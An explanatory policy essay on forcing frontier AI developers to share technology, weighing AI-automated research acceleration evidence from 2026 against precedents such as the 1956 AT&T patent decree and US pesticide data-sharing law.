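# Forced sharing of frontier AI: licensing, expiring exclusivity, open release and shared access as ways to keep leads temporary

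## What forced diffusion is and why an AI lead might last

Forced diffusion is any legal duty that requires the leader in a technology to share it with others or give them access to it. Under a compulsory licence, for instance, the owner of a protected invention must let others use it, usually for a set fee. An exclusivity term lets a developer keep a technology to itself for a fixed period, then requires it to share. A legislature could also require a company to publish what it has built, or to serve its rivals on the same terms as other customers. Some of these duties are enacted law, and some are orders from a court or regulator to a particular company. Others are proposals or hypothetical designs.

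Most technological leads shrink over time without any such duty. Engineers take what they know to new employers, papers and conference talks spread ideas, and competitors buy the product and take it apart. These leaks help keep a market contestable, meaning rivals can realistically challenge the leader. In AI, the lead is the gap in capability between the leading developer and its nearest rivals. Measuring this gap in time can give a very different impression of its size than measuring it as a ratio.

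The case for treating AI differently starts from AI-automated research, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for the extreme case, in which a system designs and develops its own successor without people, and says this is not inevitable. Even with much less automation, a developer whose models speed up its own research might pull ahead faster than knowledge of its methods spreads.

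### How a lead can widen

Suppose one developer has a capability of 2, on some scale, and another has 1. If both double every year, they reach 4 and 2, then 8 and 4. The leader stays twice as capable and the follower stays one year behind.

Now suppose a developer's growth rate depends on the capability it has already reached, so that a developer at level 1 grows by 10 per cent a year, one at level 2 by 20 per cent, and so on. The table uses invented numbers to compare two followers. One relies on its own research alone, and the other also closes a fifth of the remaining gap by copying at the end of each year.

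| Year | Leader | Follower alone | Ratio | Follower who copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 8.2 | 1.8 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 15.0 | 2.1 | 7.0 | 9.9 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 37.4 | 2.6 | 14.5 | 23.2 | 1.6 |

Without copying, the follower drops from half the leader's level to about a fourteenth, but its delay in years barely changes. It passes 2, the leader's starting level, between the fifth and sixth years, and then follows the leader's path with the same delay. When growth is fast, a constant delay becomes a very large ratio, so the length of an exclusivity term means little without an estimate of the growth rate. Copying helps a great deal at first, but the follower then starts to lose ground because it copies at a fixed pace while the leader's growth keeps accelerating.

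Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, makes this argument about countries in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (2025). He argues that a country whose growth keeps accelerating could end up producing more than 99 per cent of the world's output. He finds the objection about diffusion fairly convincing, because laggards can copy what the leader worked hard to develop. In the version on Forethought's newsletter, he concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. A company has no border controls, but it can keep its best models for internal use, which leaves rivals with less to copy.

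A model from RAND, the American research institute, uses a different method but produces a similar pair of possible outcomes. It compares rival blocs on how advanced their AI is, how widely they have deployed it, and how much hardware and capital they have accumulated. The blocs converge under some conditions, but under others the gap becomes irreversible, even with policy changes or market competition.

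### What could hold the leader back

AI research needs ideas and compute, the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run models. If experiments are the scarce input, even a thousand AI researchers working without rest will spend most of their time waiting for chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labour can replace compute, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, labour and compute were highly substitutable. In the other, which accounts for the growing size of frontier models (the most capable models of their time), adding more of one helped little without more of the other. The same data are therefore consistent with either a rapidly growing lead or one held back by limited compute, depending on how the model is specified.

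Some algorithmic improvements also help only in very large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that this slows a developer whose compute is fixed, though he guesses that the effect is small given how companies probably measure their progress. Diminishing returns also slow progress, because researchers find the easy improvements first and each further gain takes more work. Faster research only means they reach the hard problems sooner. Progress accelerates by itself only if better models add research effort faster than the problems get harder. In a July note, researchers at METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed possible bottlenecks, including data, compute and skills that do not carry over to research. They did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and could not rule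 out a long and rapid acceleration.

If all developers faced the same limit on AI capabilities, followers would catch up, since the leader would reach the limit first and the others would get there later. Unequal access to compute would not help followers in this way, because the developer with more chips would have a higher limit.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that algorithmic discoveries a company has made but not yet used can also be leaked or stolen, which speeds up other developers. With automation, fewer employees would know the secrets and be able to take them to a competitor, but rivals would have their own capable AI to help reconstruct a method from a published demonstration.

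### The evidence from 2026

The most direct evidence of acceleration comes from inside Anthropic, a leading AI company. METR staff studied its internal data and interviewed its researchers for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

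In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that doubling overall AI progress requires a much larger boost to researchers' labour. Capability is roughly training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before and overall progress doubles, efficiency must be improving two to three times as fast. Efficiency gains need both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of gains rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speedup takes about four to nine times as much labour. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she estimates a tenfold boost, which is very uncertain but close to the twelvefold boost that Anthropic staff informally report. She doubts that Anthropic could have gained as much by hiring any number of people. If she is right, a rival without comparable models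 could not catch up by hiring alone.

OpenAI's figures suggest the same. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts unseen text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026, gives OpenAI's record of this loss. METR's analysis of that record, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same withheld sample of OpenAI's own code. The logarithmic measure of loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

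Commentators disagree about how much of that jump will continue. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research at once and put idle compute to work. Such a jump happens once and does not compound. Loss is also a partial measure, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts forecasts based on such scores. Comparing them with companies' records of real work, Naam found that extrapolations from a capability index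 put the length of task that AI can reliably complete at 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

A leader that is moving fast is not necessarily pulling away from its rivals, and so far the lead has changed hands. In a November 2026 entry in a running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous blogger observes that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, which carried it past the others, and that Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025, which carried it past OpenAI. He suspects that both speedups came from the same advance, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached Anthropic about a year after OpenAI. If he is right, the advance spread through ordinary diffusion, without a mandate.

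It would also predate the period in which AI did much of the research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the Anthropic findings as moderate evidence for self-reinforcing progress, but considers compute bottlenecks still very plausible and thinks it could go either way. The case for forced diffusion therefore rests on a risk that the 2026 data make more likely but do not establish.

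The companies already guard knowledge of their methods. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the cuts removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Pachocki acknowledged that even publishing a loss curve shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands.

### Buterin's case for mandating diffusion

In *Balance of power*, a December 2025 essay on concentrated power in governments and companies, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin made a general argument for forcing technology to spread. He argues that economies of scale widen gaps between actors, because one with twice the resources of another can often make more than twice the progress. Historically, internal conflicts, slow communication and distance limited this by holding back large organisations. Knowledge also spread as people moved between companies and countries, poorer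 countries caught up through trade, and imitators reverse-engineered what they bought.

Buterin thinks that both brakes have weakened. Faster technical progress steepens the growth curve. Automation lets a small staff run a global operation with fewer of the old coordination problems. A company can also now sell the use of software or hardware while withholding the ability to inspect or change it, so control does not spread as easily as ideas do. An AI model available only over the internet is a close example, since millions of people can use it without having a copy.

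His remedy is to mandate more diffusion, and he points to precedents. The European Union has enacted a common charger rule, which makes it harder to lock customers into one company's accessories. Some American states, including California, have banned non-compete clauses, which lets employees take their skills to a rival. Copyleft software licences, which are private terms and not legislation, require those who distribute software built on shared code to publish their own code too. He goes further by proposing a tax that rises with how proprietary a product is and falls to zero for a company that shares its technology. He also favours adversarial interoperability, the practice of building products that connect to a dominant platform without its owner's permission.

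Buterin's essay is clearer about why a lead might stop eroding than about how much sharing would make it erode again. He doesn't say what rate of diffusion would offset a given rate of growth, and the table above shows how much the outcome depends on that rate. His tax would also need a measure of openness, which would be hard to apply to a model with public weights but secret training data.

### What a developer can share

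Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run and alter the model. Hosted access means using a model that stays on its developer's or a cloud provider's servers. A trade secret is valuable information that the law protects only while its owner keeps it secret, with no fixed expiry date. A patent expires, and its owner must publish the invention to get it. Each kind of sharing gives the recipient only part of what the developer has.

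| Shared | What the recipient can do | What the recipient still cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Use the published invention without being sued | Learn the unpublished know-how around it |
| Weights | Run, adapt and further train the model on its own machines | See how the developer made it, or run it without enough chips |
| Research methods | Build comparable models and improve on them | Train them without compute and data |
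| Data | Train its own models on the same material | Learn the recipe that turned the material into a model |
| Hosted access | Build products on the model and collect its answers | Inspect or alter the weights, or keep access if the provider withdraws it |
| Compute | Train and run models of its own | Learn anything of the leader's methods |

Hosted access can also spread capabilities through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Providers often forbid this in their terms, so a right to hosted access may not include it. If the lead comes from faster research, sharing weights or hosted access lets rivals use the latest model, but the leader keeps the methods that will produce the next one. But a rival that can use a strong enough model for AI development gains some of the leader's speed.

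### Two objections and four questions

One objection to forced diffusion is proliferation, the spread of dangerous capabilities to people who may misuse them. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a provider hosting a model can cut off a customer who uses it to plan an attack. Anyone who has the weights can also train away the model's refusals. Buterin accepts that wider access to powerful technology puts catastrophic harm within reach of more people. His answer is to share defensive technology openly, which depends on the defences arriving in time.

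The other objection is that forced sharing weakens investment. A developer that expects to hand over its results has less reason to spend billions obtaining them, and its rivals may prefer to wait for the handover. A duty that applies only to released products also gives the leader a reason to release less. But access to the leader's technology may lead others to invest in building on it, so the industry's total spending could rise or fall. Much depends on the fee and how long the leader has before it must share.

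Any sharing mandate therefore raises four questions. First, does it restore contestability by giving rivals the input they lack? Second, how long does it take from the start of the legal process until a rival can use what it receives, and how far does the leader advance in that time? Third, how much does it reduce investment, both by the leader and by those who would otherwise have built their own systems? Fourth, which dangerous capabilities does it spread, to whom, and can anyone take them back?

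## The 1956 order that AT&amp;T license its patents

The best evidence on how forced diffusion affects competition and research comes from a court order of January 1956 that made American Telephone & Telegraph (AT&T) license its patents to almost anyone who asked. AT&T headed the Bell System, a group of companies that owned or controlled 98 per cent of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85 per cent of its local ones. It was vertically integrated, meaning that it owned successive stages of production. Its operating companies bought all their equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric, which therefore made more than 90 per cent of American telephone equipment. Its research arm, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor and the solar cell.

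### What the government sought and what it got

In January 1949 the US government sued under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. It accused Bell of shutting rivals out of the market for telephone equipment through exclusive supply contracts and by refusing to license patents. The government wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing companies. It also wanted AT&T to buy equipment through competitive bidding and to license all its patents for reasonable royalties.

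Only the licensing survived. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) uses congressional records to explain why. The Department of Defense, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied for the company and supported its successful effort to have the case frozen in 1952, during the Korean War. After the Eisenhower administration took office, the Attorney General asked Bell to propose concessions that would do the company "no real injury". Bell offered compulsory licensing in 1954, and the two sides settled in 1956 through a consent decree, an agreement that a court makes binding.

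The decree went further on price than Bell had offered. Bell had to license all 7,820 of its existing patents, 1.3 per cent of all unexpired patents in the United States, without royalty. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse did not get the free licences because they already had patent exchanges with Bell. Bell also had to supply technical information to licensees, although foreign companies that used the patents got no technical assistance. For later patents Bell could charge a reasonable royalty. *Compulsory Licensing* (Gilbert, 2019) notes that Bell could also require applicants for these later patents to license their own relevant patents in return. The decree barred Bell from any business other than telecommunications, but it left Western Electric inside the group, so Bell remained both the main maker and the main buyer of telephone equipment. In 1959 a subcommittee of the House of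 Representatives called the decree "devoid of merit".

### How much new invention followed

Watzinger and colleagues tested whether other companies invented more once they could use Bell's patents freely. Inventors who build on a patent have to cite it even when it costs nothing to use, so citations give a rough count of follow-on inventions. They matched each Bell patent with patents from other owners that had the same publication year, technology class and number of citations before the lawsuit. They used only Bell patents published before 1949, because the suit might have changed what Bell chose to patent. The final sample had 4,533 Bell patents and 70,180 controls.

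The two groups received citations at nearly the same rate until 1954. Bell's patents began to receive more in 1955, a year after Bell had offered to license them, and the gap closed around 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired. The economists measured the decree's effect by subtracting the change in citations to the control patents from the change in citations to Bell's. They estimated that without the decree, a Bell patent would have received 0.115 citations a year from other companies between 1955 and 1960, and that the decree added 0.020, or 17 per cent. If it had the same effect on all 7,820 patents, it produced about 940 extra citations. They valued the additional inventions at up to $5.7 billion, on the generous assumption that nobody would have made them otherwise.

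The 17 per cent figure comes from the working paper. An earlier draft, *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, put the increase at 7 per cent. The abstract of the published article, by Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), reports a lasting increase outside telecommunications but gives no percentage. The American Economic Association's summary of that article, *Antitrust and innovation* (2021), puts the value at up to $5.8 billion, almost the same as in the working paper. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021), by three of the same four economists, repeats the analysis without the transistor patents. Its results imply an increase of about 17 per cent over the control average, so 17 per cent seems a better guide than 7.

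A general boom in electronics does not explain the increase in citations, because it should also have led companies that gained nothing from the decree to cite Bell more often. General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and International Telephone and Telegraph already had access to Bell's patents through a patent pool, and their citations to Bell did not rise. They accounted for 12 per cent of all citations to Bell's patents, so an increase would have been visible. Departing Bell researchers do not explain the increase either, since the extra citations came from inventors with no link to the company.

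Young and small inventors and companies made about 70 per cent of the additional citations to Bell's patents, although they made only a third of all citations. Watzinger and colleagues put an inventor or company in this group if it had filed its first patent less than ten years before citing Bell and held fewer than ten patents before 1949. The group's citations rose by 32 per cent, compared with a statistically insignificant 6 per cent for everyone else. Before the decree, Bell had charged royalties of 1 to 6 per cent of sales, with lower rates for companies that licensed their own patents in exchange. Start-ups had few patents to offer, so free licences helped them more than they helped established manufacturers.

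### Why the order failed in Bell's own market

About 42 per cent of Bell's patents applied mainly to telephone equipment, the market that the government had sued to open. The rest covered fields such as measuring instruments, audio equipment and computers, where Bell owned technology but did not sell products. Watzinger and colleagues sorted the later patents by how likely manufacturers were to use them in telephone equipment. They found that almost all the extra citations came from unrelated technologies, with no increase within telecommunications. When they counted all new patent applications, not only citations to Bell, they found some growth in telecommunications, but it was 1.4 extra applications a year in each narrow technology class that included a Bell patent, compared with 2.7 in other fields.

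The licences let rivals make telephones, but they had no one to sell them to, because Bell's operating companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones from any other manufacturer. A witness told Congress that permission to manufacture was "rather a useless thing" without a market for the product. Watzinger and colleagues found no sign that telephone technology had run out of promising ideas, since Bell's own patenting in the field did not slow. The government sued again in 1974 on much the same grounds, and that case led to the break-up of the Bell System in 1984.

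Licensing can work inside the owner's market when customers are free to switch. In 1975 Xerox settled a case with the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition agency, by agreeing to license its patents on plain-paper copiers. Each licensee could choose three patents for free and paid at most 1.5 per cent of its sales for the others. Gilbert describes a burst of competition afterwards, including a copier with a document feeder from Kodak and a small "convenience copier" from Savin, a type Xerox had ignored. He cautions that single cases are only anecdotes. Still, an office could replace a Xerox machine with a Savin without asking Xerox, whereas a household needed Bell's consent to connect a rival's telephone.

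### Licences with and without know-how

Before the decree, Bell had already begun to license its patents on the transistor, the small electronic switch and amplifier that replaced the vacuum tube. In 1952, with the antitrust suit pending, it offered standard licences for a $25,000 advance on royalties, about $245,000 in today's money. Its managers did not want to draw attention to the company's market power by charging high prices, and some of its engineers hoped to learn from other companies' improvements. In April 1952 Bell held a nine-day symposium on how transistors worked and how to manufacture them, attended by more than 100 representatives of about 40 companies. It published the material in books that engineers nicknamed "Ma Bell's cookbook". Jack Kilby, who later co-invented the integrated circuit, learned about transistors at the symposium.

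Nagler and colleagues used the same matching method on 72 transistor patents and found that citations rose by about 135 per cent over the control average. The increase began almost immediately after the symposium. Bell had cut the royalty from 5 to 2 per cent of the selling price in 1953, and the 1956 decree cut it to zero, but citations did not rise further. For these patents, being able to get a licence on standard terms mattered more than getting it free.

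The size of the effect is less certain, because the transistor was such an unusual invention that no control patent closely resembles it. The 2017 working paper, which used a broader set of transistor patents, found an increase of 52 per cent. Nagler and colleagues also compared citations to the same transistor patents from different industries, and again the increase came from outside telecommunications. They could not establish whether the licences led to inventions that nobody would otherwise have made or only led people to make them sooner.

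The study also tried to separate the value of the teaching from that of the licence. Citations from companies that attended a symposium rose by 612 per cent relative to the control average, and those from other companies rose by 99 per cent. But companies with plans for the transistor had more reason to attend, so some of that difference would have appeared without any teaching. Few companies attended, and about two-thirds of the additional citations came from those that did not. They could still read Bell's books, which suggests that written instructions conveyed much of what they needed.

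American chemical companies got much less help with the German patents they licensed after the First World War. The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 allowed US companies to use enemy-owned patents for the war effort, and a 1918 amendment led the government to confiscate them. From 1919, the Chemical Foundation licensed them to American companies. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, studied 128,953 chemical patents from 1875 to 1939, divided into 7,248 narrow fields. In 336 of these fields, American companies had licensed at least one of 727 German patents.

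After licensing began, American inventors obtained 0.151 more patents a year in each of those fields than in the others. That is nearly 25 per cent of the average of 0.619, though the headline estimate is a more cautious 20 per cent. French inventors, who could not use the licences, had no such increase. The full effect took eight to nine years to appear. Moser and Voena also found that the chemical company Du Pont's own licences had roughly four times as much effect on its inventions as licences held by other companies. This fits the idea that companies learned mainly by making the products themselves.

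American companies had a lot to learn before they could use German patents. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make a gout drug by following a confiscated German patent and failed. The German company BASF had left out critical information from its patent application for the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and American companies needed nearly a decade to reproduce the process.

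### What happened to the licensors' own research

In theory, compulsory licensing can either raise or lower investment in research. Watzinger and colleagues interpret the Bell case using a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Ufuk Akcigit, in which every patent is subject to compulsory licensing. Followers catch up more easily, so more companies compete closely and invest more as a result. But a company that takes the lead keeps it for less time, so companies have less reason to try to get ahead. Outside telecommunications, the Bell decree could only raise investment, because Bell had no business there to lose.

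*Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2015) examines the German side of the wartime licences, using 79,591 chemical patents issued in Germany. Gilbert's review adds studies by F. M. Scherer (1977) and Colleen Chien (2003) of American companies that had to license patents under antitrust and merger settlements. Some of this evidence suggests that compulsory licensing reduces invention.

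| Licensor | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bell after 1956 | Citations to its own earlier patents | Down by about a third |
| Bell after 1956 | All new patents | Slightly fewer than expected from the growth of other companies |
| German chemical inventors after 1918 | Patents in fields with licensing | Up 28 per cent relative to other fields; up 17 per cent for high-quality patents |
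| Companies in antitrust settlements (Scherer) | Patents and research spending | Fewer patents, no cut in spending |
| Companies in six merger settlements (Chien) | Patents | No significant fall in five of the six |

Bell's citations to its own patents fell, but citations from others rose by a larger number, so follow-on invention still grew overall. Bell Labs also kept expanding, from 10,000 staff in 1955 to 12,000 in 1960, though it shifted its work towards telecommunications, the only business the decree allowed. But Bell had unusually little reason to cut back. Regulators set its prices to give it a fixed rate of return, and it could still license later patents at about the old royalty rates. It also delayed patents it had already filed so that they would be issued after the decree's cut-off date and earn royalties.

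The German figures are also weaker evidence than they seem. The US government had confiscated only German companies' US patents, so those companies could still exclude rivals at home. Patenting may already have been growing slightly faster in the affected fields before 1918. But many of these fields, such as dyes and explosives, had too much capacity after the war, which should have discouraged invention. Baten and colleagues found the largest increases where there had been little competition before, which suggests that the threat of new rivals pushed some companies to invent more.

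Scherer's result is the most relevant to AI. If companies spent as much on research but patented less, they may have kept more of their discoveries secret, or stopped seeking patents they could no longer use to exclude anyone. Gilbert concludes from the whole record that occasional orders have done little harm, but he thinks frequent ones would weaken the incentive to innovate.

### Applying the evidence to AI

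A frontier AI developer's lead rests mostly on things that no patent describes, such as its weights and training methods, and on compute, which a licence cannot copy. If a court ordered a leading developer to license only its patents, rivals would be safer from lawsuits but hardly more capable. An AI version of the 1956 decree would have to make the developer share its weights or methods, and probably some of its engineers' time. In the United States, it would also face constitutional limits on taking trade secrets.

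Supervising such a transfer would be hard. Gilbert warns of long disputes over how much help the owner must give, for how long and at what price. One example is Microsoft's 2002 antitrust settlement, a court order that required the company to license the protocols that connect Windows computers to its servers. Only a few dozen companies took a licence, and thousands of technical problems with the disclosures were still unresolved in 2010. A court supervising an AI developer would need to notice if a disclosed training method lacked a crucial step, as BASF's patent application did, and the developer would have a strong incentive to omit it.

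Bell's own market shows that access to technology does little for a rival if the leader controls something else the rival needs. This lesson does not depend on patents, so it applies well to AI, where the leader could control compute, or a phone or search engine through which people reach an AI assistant. Many business customers can switch between AI models, so they are more like Xerox's customers than Bell's. But if a developer keeps its best model for its own research, that model has no outside customers for a rival to win, and a licence to the developer's older models would not change that.

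Small companies would probably benefit less from an AI licence than they did from the transistor licence. In 1952 a young company could afford a transistor licence and start making products. A start-up today could adapt licensed weights or build applications on them, but it could not afford to train a frontier model. An AI licence might therefore repeat the Bell pattern, with many new inventions in other industries but little new competition for the leader. The transistor royalties also suggest that a mandate could let the leader charge a modest fee without defeating its purpose.

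The reassuring evidence on licensors' research is much harder to apply to AI. An AI developer has no regulator guaranteeing its return, and the 1956 decree made free only the patents that Bell already held. A single transfer of that kind would not let rivals keep up with a leader that keeps accelerating. To restore contestability, a mandate would have to repeat the transfer with each generation of models, which is much closer to the case in which Acemoglu and Akcigit expect leaders to invest less. The patent cases also offer little evidence about proliferation, because Bell's patents were already public and the researchers did not study whether anyone misused the technical information that Bell had to supply with them.

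Speed may be the greatest difficulty. The decree came seven years after the government sued, long enough for the leader in the introduction's invented example to become almost nineteen times as capable. Learning to use the patents can add years more, as American chemical companies needed eight or nine years to get the full benefit of the German ones. Rivals with capable AI of their own might learn faster, but that would not shorten the lawsuit. Of the technologies in these cases, the transistor spread fastest. Bell offered licences for it three years after the government sued, and they had a measurable effect within about a year. No court had ordered Bell to offer them, though Watzinger and colleagues think it would probably have been less generous without the lawsuit.

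## Model exclusivity that expires after a fixed term

The AT&T order came seven years after the government sued. A legislature could avoid most of that delay by setting an expiry date in advance. A developer would then know, before investing, how long it could keep a model to itself and what it would have to share afterwards. Patent law has worked this way for centuries, and American pesticide law applies a similar rule to confidential test data, but no such law covers AI models.

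### The patent bargain

A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from using an invention for a limited time, usually 20 years from the application, in exchange for publishing it. In *Amgen v. Sanofi*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2023) called this exchange a "bargain". The drug company Amgen had claimed a whole class of antibodies, potentially millions more than it had taught other people to make. Its competitor Sanofi argued that Amgen's instructions for finding the rest amounted to trial and error. The Court ruled against Amgen because a patent must enable a skilled person to make and use what it claims.

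How long the exclusivity should last is a question for economics. The economist William Nordhaus, in *The Optimal Life of a Patent*, started from the fact that information costs a lot to create and little to copy, so companies may decline to create it or may keep it secret. Budish, Roin and Williams (2016), in *Patents and Research Investments*, restate his model in simple terms. A company pursues an invention only if

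p × min(t, L) × π ≥ c

where p is the chance that the research succeeds, t is the length of the patent, L is the time until the invention becomes obsolete, π is the yearly profit from a monopoly, and c is the cost of the research. A longer patent leads to some inventions that nobody would otherwise have pursued. It also prolongs high prices for inventions that companies would have made anyway. The best term is the one at which the benefit of a little more time equals the cost.

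To find that term, a legislature needs to know how much extra research an additional year of protection produces. Budish and colleagues concluded that economists had almost no credible evidence on this after nearly fifty years of work. Mariko Sakakibara and Lee Branstetter found no increase in research after Japan strengthened its patents in 1988. Studies by Yi Qian and Josh Lerner, covering 26 and 60 countries respectively, also found no increase, though one country's law may have little effect on companies that sell worldwide. Budish and colleagues' work on cancer trials implies that an extra year raises research investment by 7 to 24 per cent, but only under an assumption they call very strong. A legislature setting a term for AI would have even less evidence.

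Nordhaus's model also leaves out the effect of patents on later inventions that build on earlier ones. For AI, this effect could matter more than high prices, because a developer can use its exclusive AI model to build a better successor. The main harm from a long exclusivity term may therefore be that it widens the developer's lead.

A very short term can also backfire. Nordhaus treated the date of an invention as given, whereas in *A Minimum Optimal Patent Term* it depends on the reward. Suppose companies would make an invention in year ten if patents lasted two years, but in year four if patents lasted five. The two-year patent would expire in year twelve and the five-year patent in year nine, so rivals would get free use sooner under the longer patent. If an AI term were too short, companies could likewise develop models later, and rivals could get them later as a result.

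### A hypothetical term for AI models

Nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal for a fixed exclusivity term for AI models. Buterin's proposed tax on proprietary products would reward sharing but set no deadline. *The Third Enclosure Movement*, a preliminary abstract by Katyal, Morten and Dean, lists mandatory disclosure among the possible remedies for secrecy in generative AI, but it doesn't specify a term either. In the hypothetical design described here, a developer could keep a frontier model's weights, its training methods or both to itself for a set number of months. It would then have to license them to rivals at a regulated price or publish them.

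Weights are easier to check than training methods. A regulator can run the weights and compare the answers with those of the commercial model, but it can fully test a training method only by training a model with it. For a frontier model, that could cost as much as the original training run. Without that test, a regulator could easily miss an omission like the one in BASF's ammonia patent.

Patent law has a partial solution for inventions that words cannot fully describe. An inventor whose invention depends on a particular microorganism can deposit a sample with a recognised collection. An AI law could similarly require a developer to deposit its weights and training code with a custodian at the start of the term, so that the developer could not delay their release or alter them at the end. The custodian would then hold some of the most valuable files in the world and would need correspondingly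 strong security.

Developers have little reason to accept fixed-term exclusivity voluntarily, because they can already keep their models secret indefinitely. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that weights may fall outside copyright, since a largely automated process produces them and people make only high-level choices. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that patents cannot cover most of what drives AI progress. Trade secrecy can cover it, and does not require the developer to publish anything.

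A legislature would therefore have to either compel developers to share or offer them something they lack in return. For example, it could offer to ban rivals from distilling a model during its exclusivity term. Developers would value this, but distillation is one of the ways rivals now catch up, so the ban could leave rivals further behind until the term expired.

In the United States, a duty to publish methods might also conflict with the constitutional right to free speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that this right probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. The paper studied laws that restrict publication, but American courts also limit laws that compel speech. A duty to hand over weights may therefore be easier to defend than a duty to explain how the developer made them.

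### Pesticide data as a precedent

The closest legal precedent is the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA). A company that wants to sell a pesticide in the United States must register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit test data. These tests are expensive. The chemical company Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on its data by the time it challenged the law. If every later seller of the same chemical had to repeat the tests, the first company could keep competitors out long after its patents had expired.

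FIFRA lets the EPA rely on the first company's data when it considers a competitor's application. The U.S. Code's *Registration of pesticides* sets three successive periods for data on a new active ingredient.

| Period | What a competitor needs before the EPA will rely on the data |
|---|---|
| First 10 years after registration | The first company's written permission |
| From then until 15 years after the company submitted the data | An offer to pay the first company |
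| After that | Neither permission nor payment |

The law also prevents a dispute over money from delaying competition by barring the EPA from holding up the competitor's application while the companies settle the price. If they have not agreed on a price or a procedure for setting one after 90 days, either can start binding arbitration, and courts can overturn the result only for fraud or similar misconduct. A first company that refuses to take part loses its right to payment, and a competitor that refuses loses its registration. In *Cheminova A/S v. Griffin L.L.C.* (2002), a federal court confirmed that a company could sue to enforce an arbitration award.

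The 1972 version of the law introduced compulsory data sharing but exempted trade secrets without defining them. Companies argued that their health and safety data were trade secrets, and several courts agreed, which kept the EPA from using much of the data it held. Congress rewrote the rules in 1978. An AI law with a similar exemption would achieve very little, because almost everything that gives a frontier developer its lead is a trade secret.

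Under FIFRA, a company can also get an extra year of exclusivity for every three minor uses it registers its product for, up to three years. An AI law could grant extra months for safety research that the market does not reward. The law's 1978 amendments opened health and safety data to the public but kept most details of manufacturing processes secret. They also barred the EPA from giving the data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent. A legislature worried about proliferation could likewise limit who receives a model.

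But FIFRA gives competitors much less than an AI mandate would need to. The EPA uses the data on a competitor's behalf, so the competitor avoids the cost of testing but still has to know how to make the chemical. The law's timescale is also far too long for AI. Ten years of exclusivity seems modest for a pesticide, which can take 14 to 22 years to develop. If AI capability doubled every six months, it would double 20 times in ten years, and the leader's newest model would be about a million times as capable as the one it had to share.

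### When forced disclosure takes property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Monsanto argued that the pesticide law did this, and a trial court agreed. The case went to the U.S. Supreme Court, and *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) remains the leading decision on whether the government can make a company share its secrets.

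The Court held that trade secrets are property. Whether the EPA had taken Monsanto's trade secrets depended mainly on what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted them. Before October 1972, the law promised no secrecy, so using data submitted then was not a taking. From then until the end of September 1978, the law explicitly promised to protect trade secrets, and breaking that promise would be a taking unless arbitration gave Monsanto adequate compensation. After that, Monsanto knew that its exclusivity would expire and submitted data anyway to get its products registered, which the Court said "can hardly be called a taking".

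The Supreme Court also accepted that increasing competition was a public purpose, even if Monsanto's competitors benefited most directly. It held that the trial court was wrong to block the law, since a company that received too little compensation could sue the government for the difference.

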